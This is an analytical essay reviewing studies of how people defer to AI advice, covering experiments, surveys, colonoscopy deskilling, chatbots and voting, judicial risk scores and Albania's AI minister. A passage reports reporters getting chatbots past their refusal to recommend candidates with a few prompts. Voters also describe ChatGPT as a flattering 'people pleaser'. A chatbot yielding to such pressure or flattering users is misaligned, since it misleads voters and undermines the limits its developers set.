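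Time pressure could make matters worse, and Daniel often has to decide in the middle of a busy evening. In an experiment with 485 people, Shaw and Nave gave some participants only 30 seconds for each puzzle. This group followed 67.4 per cent of the correct advice and 72.3 per cent of the wrong advice, so they showed no sign of telling the two apart. People without a time limit did only slightly better, following 80.3 per cent of the correct advice and 74.6 per cent of the wrong advice, and the difference between the groups could easily be due to chance.

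### Saying "I don't know"

A person can reject an AI's answer without having a better one, by declining to judge. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) tested whether people still do this when an AI offers them an answer. In five experiments with 3,132 people, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. They chose details that people seldom write about online, so the language model, Step 3.5 Flash, got nearly all of them wrong. Participants could always decline to answer.

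In the first experiment, people without AI declined to answer 36 per cent of the questions, and people who could consult it declined 6 per cent. Later experiments added payment. Participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. The table shows the results of the two experiments that reminded participants of these terms at every question.

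| How the AI's answer appeared | Payment for accuracy | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| When participants asked for it | No | 32% | 2% |
| When participants asked for it | Yes | 41% | 8% |
| Automatically | No | 35% | 1% |
| Automatically | Yes | 39% | 7% |

Payment made people more likely to decline to answer, by a similar amount whether or not they had AI. Marcoccia and colleagues had predicted a smaller effect for people with AI. Payment also made people ask for the AI's answer less often, about 4.5 times out of six instead of 5.3. It therefore restored some of their caution, but they were still far more willing to answer than people who had no AI.

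The AI led people away from correct answers as well as filling gaps in their knowledge. Unpaid participants without AI answered 27.5 per cent of the questions correctly, while those with it answered 9.2 per cent correctly, a drop of about two-thirds. Many participants must therefore have accepted the AI's answer when they knew the right one or could have guessed it. In the one experiment that measured confidence, unpaid participants with AI rated theirs at 76 out of 100, compared with 30 for those without.

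Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation to a reliable tool, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who thinks the AI has a 70 per cent chance of being right should expect to gain 4 cents on average by repeating its answer, and nothing by declining to answer. She should answer whenever she thinks the AI is more likely to be right than wrong. That belief would have been reasonable for many chatbots. When Marcoccia and colleagues put the same questions to three leading commercial models, all three failed on the hardest but were often right on the others. The participants may therefore have overrated this AI without losing sight of their own ignorance. As Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge, nobody has tested whether people become equally unwilling to decline when the AI's advice is usually right.

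Declining to judge can be more valuable in moral matters than in film trivia. A woman who can't decide whether her mother should move into a care home may need to stay undecided for several weeks while she visits homes and finds out what her mother is afraid of. If a chatbot gives her an answer on the first evening, she may never make those visits. Krügel and colleagues similarly suggest that advice offers an easy way out of a dilemma. But she cares about her mother far more than the participants cared about a cartoon turtle, and may be much less willing to accept the first plausible answer.

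### Suggestions that people don't notice

People can overrule advice only if they realise they are receiving it. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that suggested text as they typed, which the researchers had set to favour one side. Waldron (2023) reports in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* that people with the assistant were twice as likely to write a paragraph that agreed with it. They were also more likely to express the same opinion in a survey afterwards.

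Warning people about an AI assistant's bias may not stop it from changing their attitudes. *Bias in AI Autocomplete Suggestions Leads to Attitude Shift on Societal Issues* (Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues, 2024) describes two preregistered experiments with 2,582 people in total, which again found that attitudes moved towards the assistant's position. Some participants learned about the bias before they wrote and others afterwards, but neither warning prevented the shift, according to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*. This was surprising because similar warnings had protected people against misinformation in earlier research.

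One explanation is that people partly persuade themselves. Someone who builds a sentence around a suggested phrase has made the case in her own words, and psychologists have long found that stating a view can make people more inclined to hold it. Digital Watch reports that the suggestions changed opinions more than ready-made arguments did. A warning to distrust the assistant may not help someone who already feels that the argument is her own.

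These experiments are evidence of influence with very little deference. A person who lets software finish her sentence is usually saving time, and needn't think it knows more than she does about social media. The results are more damaging to the deflationary view's explanation of why influence stays ordinary. That explanation relies on people being vigilant towards sources they have reason to doubt, and a warning gives them such a reason. Participants in the trolley experiment thought they would have reached the same judgement without ChatGPT, so they would have had equally little occasion to be vigilant.

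### When the AI goes away

People who repeat an AI's error after the AI is gone can't be obeying it. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested for such errors with an invented disease. Participants judged whether each patient was ill from an image of tissue containing dark and light cells. For half of the participants, mostly dark cells meant the patient was ill, and for the others the rule was reversed. Some participants also saw a supposed AI's label for each image. The label was right for 50 of the 60 images, but wrong for all ten in which the cells were split 40 to 60 in one particular direction.

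In the second experiment, which had 199 participants, people working alone misjudged 6 per cent of these ten images, and people using the AI misjudged 35 per cent. Everyone then classified 25 more images without help. People who had used the AI still misjudged 18 per cent of the 40–60 images, compared with 5 per cent for people who had not. They also carried the error over to five images with equal numbers of dark and light cells, which neither the rule nor the AI had covered. On average, they put 2.9 of these in the category the AI had wrongly favoured, compared with 2.2 for the others.

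A third experiment found that practising alone first did not protect people from the AI's mistakes. Participants who began without the AI misjudged 7 per cent of the 40–60 images, then 37 per cent once the AI started labelling them. Those who began with the AI misjudged 37 per cent, and still misjudged 33 per cent after losing it. About four in five participants said they had noticed that the AI made mistakes, but noticing was not enough to make them reject those mistakes or stop repeating them.

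In both experiments, people made more of the AI's errors in the second half of the AI-assisted phase than in the first. Vicente and Matute suggest that they may have come to trust the AI more or grown tired. Scores also varied widely, which suggests that some people copied the AI nearly every time while many others rarely did.

Vicente and Matute describe this as long-term influence, but they removed the AI and tested people within a single session. The participants may have needed a little time to start looking carefully again. They may also have learned a new rule from the labels, as a trainee might assume that a supervisor who is usually right must see something in the difficult cases. Errors from inattention would probably disappear with practice. A false rule could last much longer, because people who have learned one don't realize that anything is wrong.

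This second possibility makes loss on withdrawal a less reliable sign of authority. If Daniel's chatbot stopped working, he might not know what to do about the next late waiter, and both he and his staff would notice. But if he had learned from two years of its verdicts to treat lateness as disrespect, he would fine people without hesitation. He would seem independent again, but he would still be applying a standard he had never examined.

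Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, found a similar effect in a task closer to everyday social life. Participants judged whether a group of 12 faces looked more sad or more happy overall, then saw a biased AI's answer and could change their own. When the AI disagreed, they switched about a third of the time. Over time, the answers they gave before seeing the AI's also became more biased, so earlier exchanges had changed how they judged new faces. But the AI remained part of the task throughout, so this is weaker evidence than Vicente and Matute's experiments of what happens after the AI is withdrawn.

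### Doctors who go back to working without AI

The best-known evidence of deskilling in real work comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied examinations that doctors carried out without AI at four centres in Poland, before and after the centres introduced AI to point out possible growths on the screen. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of these patients in the three months before the change and 22.4 per cent in the three months after.

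Shaw and Nave cite the study as evidence that repeatedly deferring to an AI can erode unaided skill. The results are consistent with that claim, and inexperience can't explain the fall in detection because the doctors were experienced. But the study was observational, so nobody randomly chose which doctors would work with AI, and there were no similar centres without AI to show whether detection would have fallen anyway. Patients in the later months may have been healthier, or the doctors busier. Budzyń and colleagues also didn't measure how often the doctors deferred to the AI.

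Even if AI caused the fall, three months seems a short time for experienced doctors to lose a skill. They may have got used to waiting for a marker to appear on the screen, and searched less actively when there was none. In that case they had lost a habit of attention, and could perhaps recover it in a few weeks of working without AI. The study didn't follow them for long enough without AI to show whether they would.

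### Moral judgement as a skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave an early account of how something similar could happen to moral judgement. Her 2015 article on moral deskilling begins with manual work, where machines took over tasks that had once trained people in a craft. A weaver's apprentice who only minds a power loom, for example, never learns to weave. On the Aristotelian view Vallor draws on, people learn to be fair or tactful much as they learn a craft, by trying repeatedly in real situations and seeing how others respond. Through this experience they develop practical wisdom, the ability to see what a particular situation calls for. Vallor argued that if technology takes over the situations in which people practise, they may never acquire this wisdom.

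Vallor's examples included weapons that act without a soldier's decision and robots that care for frail people. A daughter who washes and feeds her father learns patience, and learns to tell when he wants help and when he wants to be left alone. If a robot does the work, he may get excellent care while she learns neither. Vallor didn't think this outcome was inevitable, and she allowed that technology could also help people develop moral skills.

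The argument applies to moral advice only if asking a chatbot replaces the practice that matters. When Daniel asks one whether to fine the waiter, he misses some practice in weighing reasons, but he may still have to tell the waiter what he decided, see how he reacts and deal with the resentment in the kitchen.

The risk is probably greater for people who are still learning. Daniel has learned from decades of quarrels and apologies, and if he stops practising he may only become rusty. A 14-year-old who asks a chatbot how to respond every time she falls out with a friend might never learn to do it unaided. The colonoscopy study can't be used to test this difference because it involved experienced doctors. Vicente and Matute's experiments can't either, because practising on 40 images is too little to count as an education.

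### From right answers to moral questions

People who accepted a false answer about a turtle might not accept a false verdict about a friend. They had no opinion about the turtle and nothing to lose by being wrong. On moral questions, people often have a view before they ask. Marcoccia and colleagues note that, in research on advice generally, people usually move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's answer. In Landes and colleagues' laptop dilemma, the typical participant still favoured keeping the promise after reading selfish advice. If people resist advice because they already have a view, they will find it hardest to overrule an AI on moral questions that are new to them, such as whether to tell a cousin about the result of a genetic test.

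The social judgements in *Stereotypical bias amplification and reversal in an experimental model of human interaction* are an intermediate case. Participants chose character traits for men and women with suggestions from an AI. Suggestions that matched gender stereotypes made their choices more stereotyped, and suggestions that contradicted the stereotypes reversed the pattern. This happened whether the AI gave only recommendations or included them in a short character description. People already have many beliefs about men and women, so having a view doesn't guarantee that they will stick to it. But participants may have had no particular view about the individuals in the experiment, and the researchers measured the effect while the AI was present.

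The lack of an agreed right answer could also make it harder to learn when to overrule an AI. Landes and colleagues' participants could recognise absurd advice, but after the useless version of AdviceAI gave one sensible-looking answer to a moral dilemma, they raised their rating of its advice from about −33 to about 1, close to the middle of the scale. That one answer repaired most of the damage to its reputation. A satnav would probably have taken longer to regain their trust after giving them clearly wrong directions.

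Unlike puzzles, moral questions also give people a motive to hand over the decision. *Trusting machines with morality* (Hüholt and Szech, 2026) found, in experiments with 5,639 participants, that people delegate moral decisions to AI partly to shift responsibility. They justify this by adjusting their beliefs about what the AI can do, which is easier when its abilities are unclear. Daniel might dread sacking a waiter with two children and persuade himself that the chatbot understands fairness better than he does. He could still judge the case himself, but he would rather not. Paying him to be accurate wouldn't help, because he is trying to avoid responsibility rather than to be accurate.

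None of these studies took an AI away from people who had relied on it for moral advice for months. Vicente and Matute withdrew theirs after people had used it for less than an hour on a made-up diagnostic task, and the Polish doctors used theirs to look for growths. The evidence makes it plausible that people who lost access to a chatbot would repeat its moral errors, or judge less carefully for a while. It can't show whether this would happen, how large the effect would be or how long it would last.

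Such a loss would also be harder to detect than a missed adenoma. Researchers couldn't count wrong verdicts, but they could check whether a person still treats like cases alike and notices facts that matter. Before her office bought its system, Helen could usually tell when an applicant was afraid of the man who had come with her. After two years of approving the system's decisions, she might look only at the file and miss that fear. She would then overrule the system less often, and her managers could easily conclude that the system had improved.

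## Do publics and institutions treat AI verdicts as binding?

Daniel may treat his chatbot's opinion of the late waiter as final, but if the waiter disputes the fine, Daniel can't settle the matter by showing him the chatbot's answer. He could if the staff had agreed to let the chatbot decide such disputes, or if an employment tribunal accepted its verdicts. Political authority, unlike a private habit, requires recognition by others. Surveys can show whether people say they would treat an AI's verdicts as binding, but the conduct of officials who already work with scoring software is better evidence.

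### Trust in chatbots and in elected officials

The best-known figure comes from the Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, which draws on seven rounds of surveys with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries. It reports that 58 per cent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. According to the newsletter of the technology organisation Project Liberty (2025), however, 58 per cent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 per cent trusted elected officials to do so. On this description, participants rated chatbots and officials separately rather than choosing between them. If the same people answered both questions, between 30 and 58 per cent trusted their chatbot but not their officials.

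The sample also limits what the figure can show. According to Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders*, the survey round behind it had 1,052 participants in 68 countries, about 15 per country on average. They answered through an AI-enabled interface, and people willing to do that may like AI more than others in their country do. The Collective Intelligence Project itself has published a lower figure, 50 per cent, for what seems to be the same question in a round of almost the same size.

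The wording matters more than the exact percentage. People want a doctor or a lawyer to act in their best interests, but a representative must act for many people whose interests conflict, and may raise one voter's taxes to pay for another's hospital. A chatbot seldom has to take anything from its user for someone else's benefit, so it is easier to trust in this sense. The other results fit this explanation. The Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that family doctors and public research institutions were the only sources people trusted more than their chatbots. Trust in faith and community leaders was about 12 percentage points lower than in chatbots. Participants also trusted the chatbots more than the companies that make them, although those companies control how the chatbots behave.

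About 38 per cent of participants thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their government representatives. Agreement rose slightly over three rounds in 2025 but stayed below half. Even those who agreed might not accept an AI's decision as binding. A taxpayer can believe that a good economist would write a better budget than parliament and still believe that only parliament may set her taxes.

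*Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports that respondents in the United Kingdom and Japan were open to members of parliament using AI as a tool, but deeply resistant to handing democratic decisions to machines. People can therefore think poorly of politicians without wanting software to replace them.

### Religious practice and the moral authority of AI

In two preregistered surveys in 2025, Zheng et al. asked 695 Americans how far they agreed that chatbots are "trusted authorities" for moral advice, how often they asked a chatbot for such advice, and how often they prayed and attended religious services. More religiously active people asked AI for moral advice more often (r = 0.31 in the first survey and 0.33 in the second).

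They were also more likely to regard chatbots as authorities, but this link was less reliable. In the second survey, it shrank by more than half and was no longer statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for age, education, income, social status and politics.

Zheng et al. then estimated how much of the connection between religious practice and asking AI was explained by other attitudes. In the first survey, a general habit of seeking moral advice, measured with 13 sources that were neither religious nor AI, explained about 70 per cent of it, and the belief that AI is an authority explained about 20 per cent. In the second survey, the shares were about 45 and 23 per cent. General respect for authority explained none of the connection once the researchers allowed for the other attitudes.

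Religious practice predicted use of AI more strongly among people with good access to other moral advisers. This gives some support to the deflationary view, since it suggests that people use chatbots more alongside these advisers than in place of them. People who saw chatbots as authorities consulted them more often. However, each survey questioned people only once, so the surveys can't show whether this belief led to more frequent use or resulted from it. Those who think influence grows into authority would expect the belief to result from use.

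Religious institutions have been much less welcoming than their members. Zheng et al. note that Pope Leo XIV has warned against relying on AI as an oracle. They also describe an AI "priest" on Catholic.com that lost its clerical title within two days of its launch in 2024, after a public backlash. The Conversation reports that most religious chatbots have no official approval. When a Sikh governing body, the SGPC, objected to one, a spokesperson for the chatbot's developers said they had never intended to disobey any Sikh directive. They treated the SGPC, not their chatbot, as the authority on Sikh teaching. A believer may still follow a religious chatbot in private, but other believers have no duty to accept its answers.

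### How many voters consult chatbots

Estimates of how many voters use AI vary widely, mainly because researchers have asked different groups different questions. The table compares four estimates. The British figure comes from the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. The three American figures, all from the 2026 midterm campaign, come from Tech Times UK's *Voters Are Turning to ChatGPT for Election Advice* (2026), Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026) and a newspaper report of a Yale University study, Asharq Al-Awsat's *دراسة أميركية*.

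| Reported by | Participants | What they did | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Institute | 2,499 UK adults, around the 2024 general election | Sought information directly relevant to their vote | 13% of eligible voters |
| Tech Times UK | US voters, September 2026 | Consulted chatbots about election news and voting | About 20% |
| Pew Research Center | 5,273 US adults, 12–18 October 2026 | Used chatbots for information about the 2026 elections | 8% |
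| Asharq Al-Awsat | About 2,500 weekly chatbot users in 35 US states, October 2026 | Asked for help in choosing a Senate candidate, during an experiment | 36% |

The Yale figure is the highest because the study recruited regular users and had them talk to a chatbot about the election. It shows what such people ask when given a chatbot, not how many would have thought to ask. Use may also have risen quickly as polling day approached. Lebanon24's *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل صناديق الاقتراع الأميركية.. 36% استشاروه بشأن المرشحين* describes a survey by the National Conference on Citizenship, an American non-profit, in which 25 per cent had used chatbots to learn about candidates, up from 14 per cent two weeks earlier. Only about 22 per cent had much confidence that AI would give neutral information about candidates.

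The Pew survey is the most useful because it separates information from recommendations. Of those using chatbots for the elections, 76 per cent wanted to know where candidates stood on the issues and 71 per cent wanted to check claims they had come across. Forty per cent wanted suggestions for how to vote, which is about 3 per cent of American adults, since only 8 per cent used chatbots for the elections at all. That could be several million people, enough to matter in a close race if most of them received and followed the same advice, but it is far too few to say that the public leaves its voting decisions to AI.

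In Pew Research Center's *How Americans Followed the 2026 Midterm Results* (2026), 1 per cent of respondents named chatbots as their main source for the election results, compared with 29 per cent who named television.

### From information to a recommendation

A chatbot can affect a vote without recommending a candidate. A voter who relies on it only for facts may still lose her vote if it gives her the wrong registration date. NPR's *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters* (2026) reports tests of seven AI services by the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. In October 2026, 13.9 per cent of answers to practical questions about voting were outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9 per cent contained errors that could mislead a voter. Claude gave wrong or outdated information in about a third of its answers. Anthropic replied that the researchers' method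 of access may have left some safeguards inactive, but the researchers said they had found comparable results through Claude's website.

Chatbots are supposed to be more careful about recommending candidates, but the results depend on how researchers test them. Researchers at Princeton University had 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races send identical questions from their own accounts. In a typical question, the user named one priority, such as the cost of living, and asked whom to vote for. CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports that ChatGPT explicitly recommended a candidate in only 2 of 576 answers before the election.

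In the Yale study, ChatGPT recommended a candidate in 79 per cent of conversations in which users shared their political positions and asked for help choosing. Claude did so in 40 per cent, and Grok and Gemini fell in between. When users asked for a recommendation without describing their views, only Grok gave one with any regularity, in 14 per cent of cases. The two studies are compatible because the Princeton questions revealed a single priority and the exchanges ended after one reply, whereas the Yale participants could talk for as long as they liked.

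In NPR's own test, reporters posed as three New York voters and asked five chatbots to recommend candidates. All five refused at first. The reporters then said they were in a hurry and wanted a quick list that matched their politics, and within two or three prompts every chatbot except Gemini had supplied one. Audits that use a single prompt will therefore underestimate how often people receive recommendations in ordinary conversation.

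ChatGPT's restraint also weakened after polling day. About a week later, the Princeton researchers repeated their questions with 167 users, this time asking ChatGPT whom the users should have voted for. It named a candidate in 34 of 616 answers. The researchers can't tell whether this changed because the election was over or because the question was in the past tense. Half of the recommendations came with ChatGPT's memory switched off, so that half didn't depend on what it had learned about the user. The recommendations came too late to affect anyone's vote, but they could affect whether users regret how they voted.

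A voter who asks a chatbot to match candidates to their stated views only partly defers to it, because the voter supplies the standard and the chatbot applies it, much as in the moral adviser that Giubilini and Savulescu proposed. Voters have used matching tools for decades. In the Netherlands, StemWijzer and Kieskompas match people to parties based on their opinions about a fixed list of statements.

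Before the general election of October 2025, the Dutch data protection authority compared four chatbots with these tools. It described voters whose views fitted particular parties and asked the chatbots which party each voter should choose. In more than half of cases, the chatbots put one of the same two parties first: the far-right PVV or the left-wing alliance GroenLinks–PvdA. Some other parties almost never came first, even when the description matched their positions. The authority warned people not to use chatbots for voting advice. The centrist party D66, which the chatbots had seldom ranked first, narrowly won the most votes in the election. This doesn't prove that voters ignored the chatbots' advice, because most may never have asked for it.

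Tests in other countries have also found that chatbots favour some parties, though not the same kind everywhere. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) reports that the most popular chatbots all tended to favour certain Danish parties when asked for voting advice, and that their general leaning was centrist or left of centre. Stanford FSI's *Voters Increasingly Use AI as Political Advisor* describes an experiment during Japan's February 2026 election, in which left-leaning positions led five AI models to recommend the Japanese Communist Party. The Stanford researchers attribute their results to which sources the models could read. NPR reports that campaigns now write material for chatbots to pick up and repeat. Voters who think a chatbot is neutral may therefore be getting advice that favours whichever party published the most.

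These tests show that following a chatbot's recommendation could lead a voter away from her own views, but they can't show how many people follow one. Some voters interviewed by reporters used chatbots without fully deferring to them. In NPR's *People are asking ChatGPT to help them decide how to vote* (2026), Adam Johnson of West Virginia spent hours going through his ballot with ChatGPT, giving it his own criteria, but called it a "people pleaser" that would speak well of whatever he favoured. Lisa Veldran, a retired council employee in Wisconsin, had Gemini make a table of candidates but didn't think it should determine her vote.

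The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a Los Angeles Democrat, Taylor, who wanted to keep a Republican, Spencer Pratt, out of the final round of the mayoral election but couldn't choose between two other candidates. After she rephrased her question, Claude gave her something closer to a verdict by advising her to vote for Karen Bass, the incumbent. The advice was about tactics, because Taylor had already decided what she wanted to achieve. Pratt lost, and the other two both advanced.

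To measure obedience, researchers would have to find undecided voters who ask a chatbot for a recommendation, have it name a randomly chosen suitable candidate without arguing for them, and ask the voters afterwards how they voted. The persuasion trials in earlier elections come close, but their chatbots argued for a candidate. Even if many voters obeyed, AI would have political authority only if institutions gave its verdicts some force.

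### Judges and risk scores

Courts in the United States began using risk scores long before chatbots existed, and many use them now. The scores add up points for facts such as earlier convictions and missed court dates to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. These tools are far simpler than today's AI, but they are a useful comparison because they can't hold a conversation, so any authority they have must come from something other than persuasive argument.

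The legal scholar Megan Stevenson studied Kentucky, which made risk scores a mandatory part of bail decisions in 2011. The default was to release low-risk and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money, and a judge who wanted to demand it had to give a reason. Such a rule is almost exactly what recognition by others requires.

Stevenson compared bail decisions before and after the law, using records of more than a million criminal cases. At first, judges released many more people without requiring money bail. But the share of defendants who got out of jail before trial rose only slightly, and the changes faded over the following years as judges returned to their old habits. Judges released 29 per cent of defendants without money bail at the first bail decision, compared with the roughly 90 per cent they would have released if they had always followed the recommendations.

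A comparison over time in one state can't rule out other causes, though the abrupt change when the law took effect is easier to attribute to the law than the slow drift is. Missed court dates and offences before trial increased, which may have made judges warier of the recommendations, but the drift could equally have come from habit.

From 2002, judges across Virginia received a risk score when they sentenced people for certain non-violent crimes. A low score came with a recommendation to consider alternatives to prison or jail, which judges were free to ignore. Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac found that the scores led judges to give people with high scores longer sentences than they would have before, and people with low scores shorter ones. They found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to use the scores less over time.

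Part of the explanation is how judges treated young defendants. Young people are more likely to reoffend, so the formula gave them higher scores. Judges often gave them lighter sentences anyway, because they considered young people less to blame. The judges may have accepted the prediction completely and still thought that it didn't settle what a 19-year-old deserved. In Raz's terms, the score influenced the judges without preempting their other reasons.

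More recent research suggests that an explicit recommendation can influence judges more than the score alone. The economist Alex Albright compared Kentucky bail cases in which judges received a recommendation with others in which they did not. Recommending leniency made judges more lenient in borderline cases, beyond any effect of the information in the score. Albright attributes this to the protection from blame that the recommendation gave them. If a judge releases a man who then attacks someone, the judge can point out that the official tool advised it.

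Kosuke Imai and colleagues found in a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, that providing a risk assessment made little overall difference to bail decisions. The trial involved only one judge, so it can't show how judges in general respond, but it does show that a court can introduce such a tool without deferring to it.

### Authority without persuasion

Albright's result matters because it can hold even if the judge doesn't think the software is right. Kentucky gave the score official weight through a legal default. Working conditions can have the same effect even where the law leaves staff free to disagree.

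A benefits officer might have to process 60 claims in an eight-hour day, which gives her eight minutes for each. She can overrule the software, but only by writing a justification that takes 20 minutes. She thinks nine of the 60 verdicts are wrong, but correcting them all would take an extra three hours, so she corrects the two worst and approves the rest. Seven families then receive the software's verdict, even though it hasn't persuaded the officer responsible for the decision.

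Something similar may have happened in Poland, where job centres began using software in 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories, which determined what help they could receive. Staff could change the category but did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish civil rights group, linked this to lack of time, fear of having to justify a change to supervisors, and a belief that the software was objective. Only the last of these is deference. Staff may also have usually agreed with the software, so the low figure alone doesn't show that they had stopped using their own judgement.

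Liability can also encourage officials to defer to the software. If the result is bad, an official who followed the software shares the blame with whoever chose it, while one who overruled it takes the blame alone. This seems to conflict with Myers and Everett's finding that people placed more blame on someone who followed an AI's moral advice than on someone who followed a human's. But their participants were judging private individuals who had chosen to listen to an AI, whereas a judge who follows a recommendation that her state has officially adopted is complying with policy. If that explains the difference, official recognition creates the motive to defer rather than growing out of people's trust, and the motive would be just as strong if the software recommended detention.

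However, authority that rests on rules and workloads is easier to remove than a habit of mind. Poland's Constitutional Tribunal ruled against the job-centre system in 2018, and the government abolished it the following year without caseworkers having to unlearn anything. In Kentucky, judges could depart from the default without a change in the law, because giving a reason took little effort.

The Kentucky judges also had years of experience in setting bail without the score. Arguments about gradual disempowerment concern institutions where people no longer have such experience, and the risk-score studies can't show what happens there. A judge who had never decided a bail case unaided might find it much harder to return to relying on their own judgement. Modern systems also do more than add up points. If the tool could draft a persuasive reason for its recommendation, a judge who disagreed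 would have to rebut that reason as well as overrule the score.

### Albania's AI minister

The most prominent attempt to give an AI official standing came in September 2025, when Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, named a chatbot called Diella minister for public procurement. Diella had started that January as an assistant on the government's public services website. Rama said it would gradually take over decisions about tenders, the competitions through which the state chooses its suppliers, and that this would make tenders free of corruption. Project Liberty's newsletter saw the appointment as a sign of how quickly trust in AI was becoming political reality.

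Diella, the virtual minister, had much less legal power than its title suggested. The president's decree made Rama responsible for setting it up and running it, so he answered for whatever it did. Under procurement law, the public body making the purchase awards the contract. Diella's recommendation could bind bidders only if that body adopted it or parliament changed the law.

Opposition politicians also challenged the appointment, calling it unconstitutional and protesting when the government played a video of Diella addressing parliament later that month. In October, Rama announced that Diella would have 83 "children", digital assistants for the members of parliament from his party. These assistants would take notes, a much more limited role than awarding motorway contracts.

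In December, anti-corruption prosecutors accused the head of the state agency that developed Diella of rigging tenders, and a court placed her under house arrest. The accusation concerned people rather than the chatbot, but it exposed a weakness in Rama's argument, because someone still has to decide which documents the software reads, how it scores a bid and when to update it. Officials who control those choices could continue to favour a friend's company and attribute the result to an apparently incorruptible minister.

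An appeal by a losing bidder would be a good test of whether Diella's verdicts are binding. If the reviewers asked whether the officials had good reasons for awarding the contract, Diella would be an adviser, despite its unusual title. If they asked only whether Diella had given the winner the highest score, its verdict would have become binding, even if the reviewers all privately thought it had chosen the wrong company.
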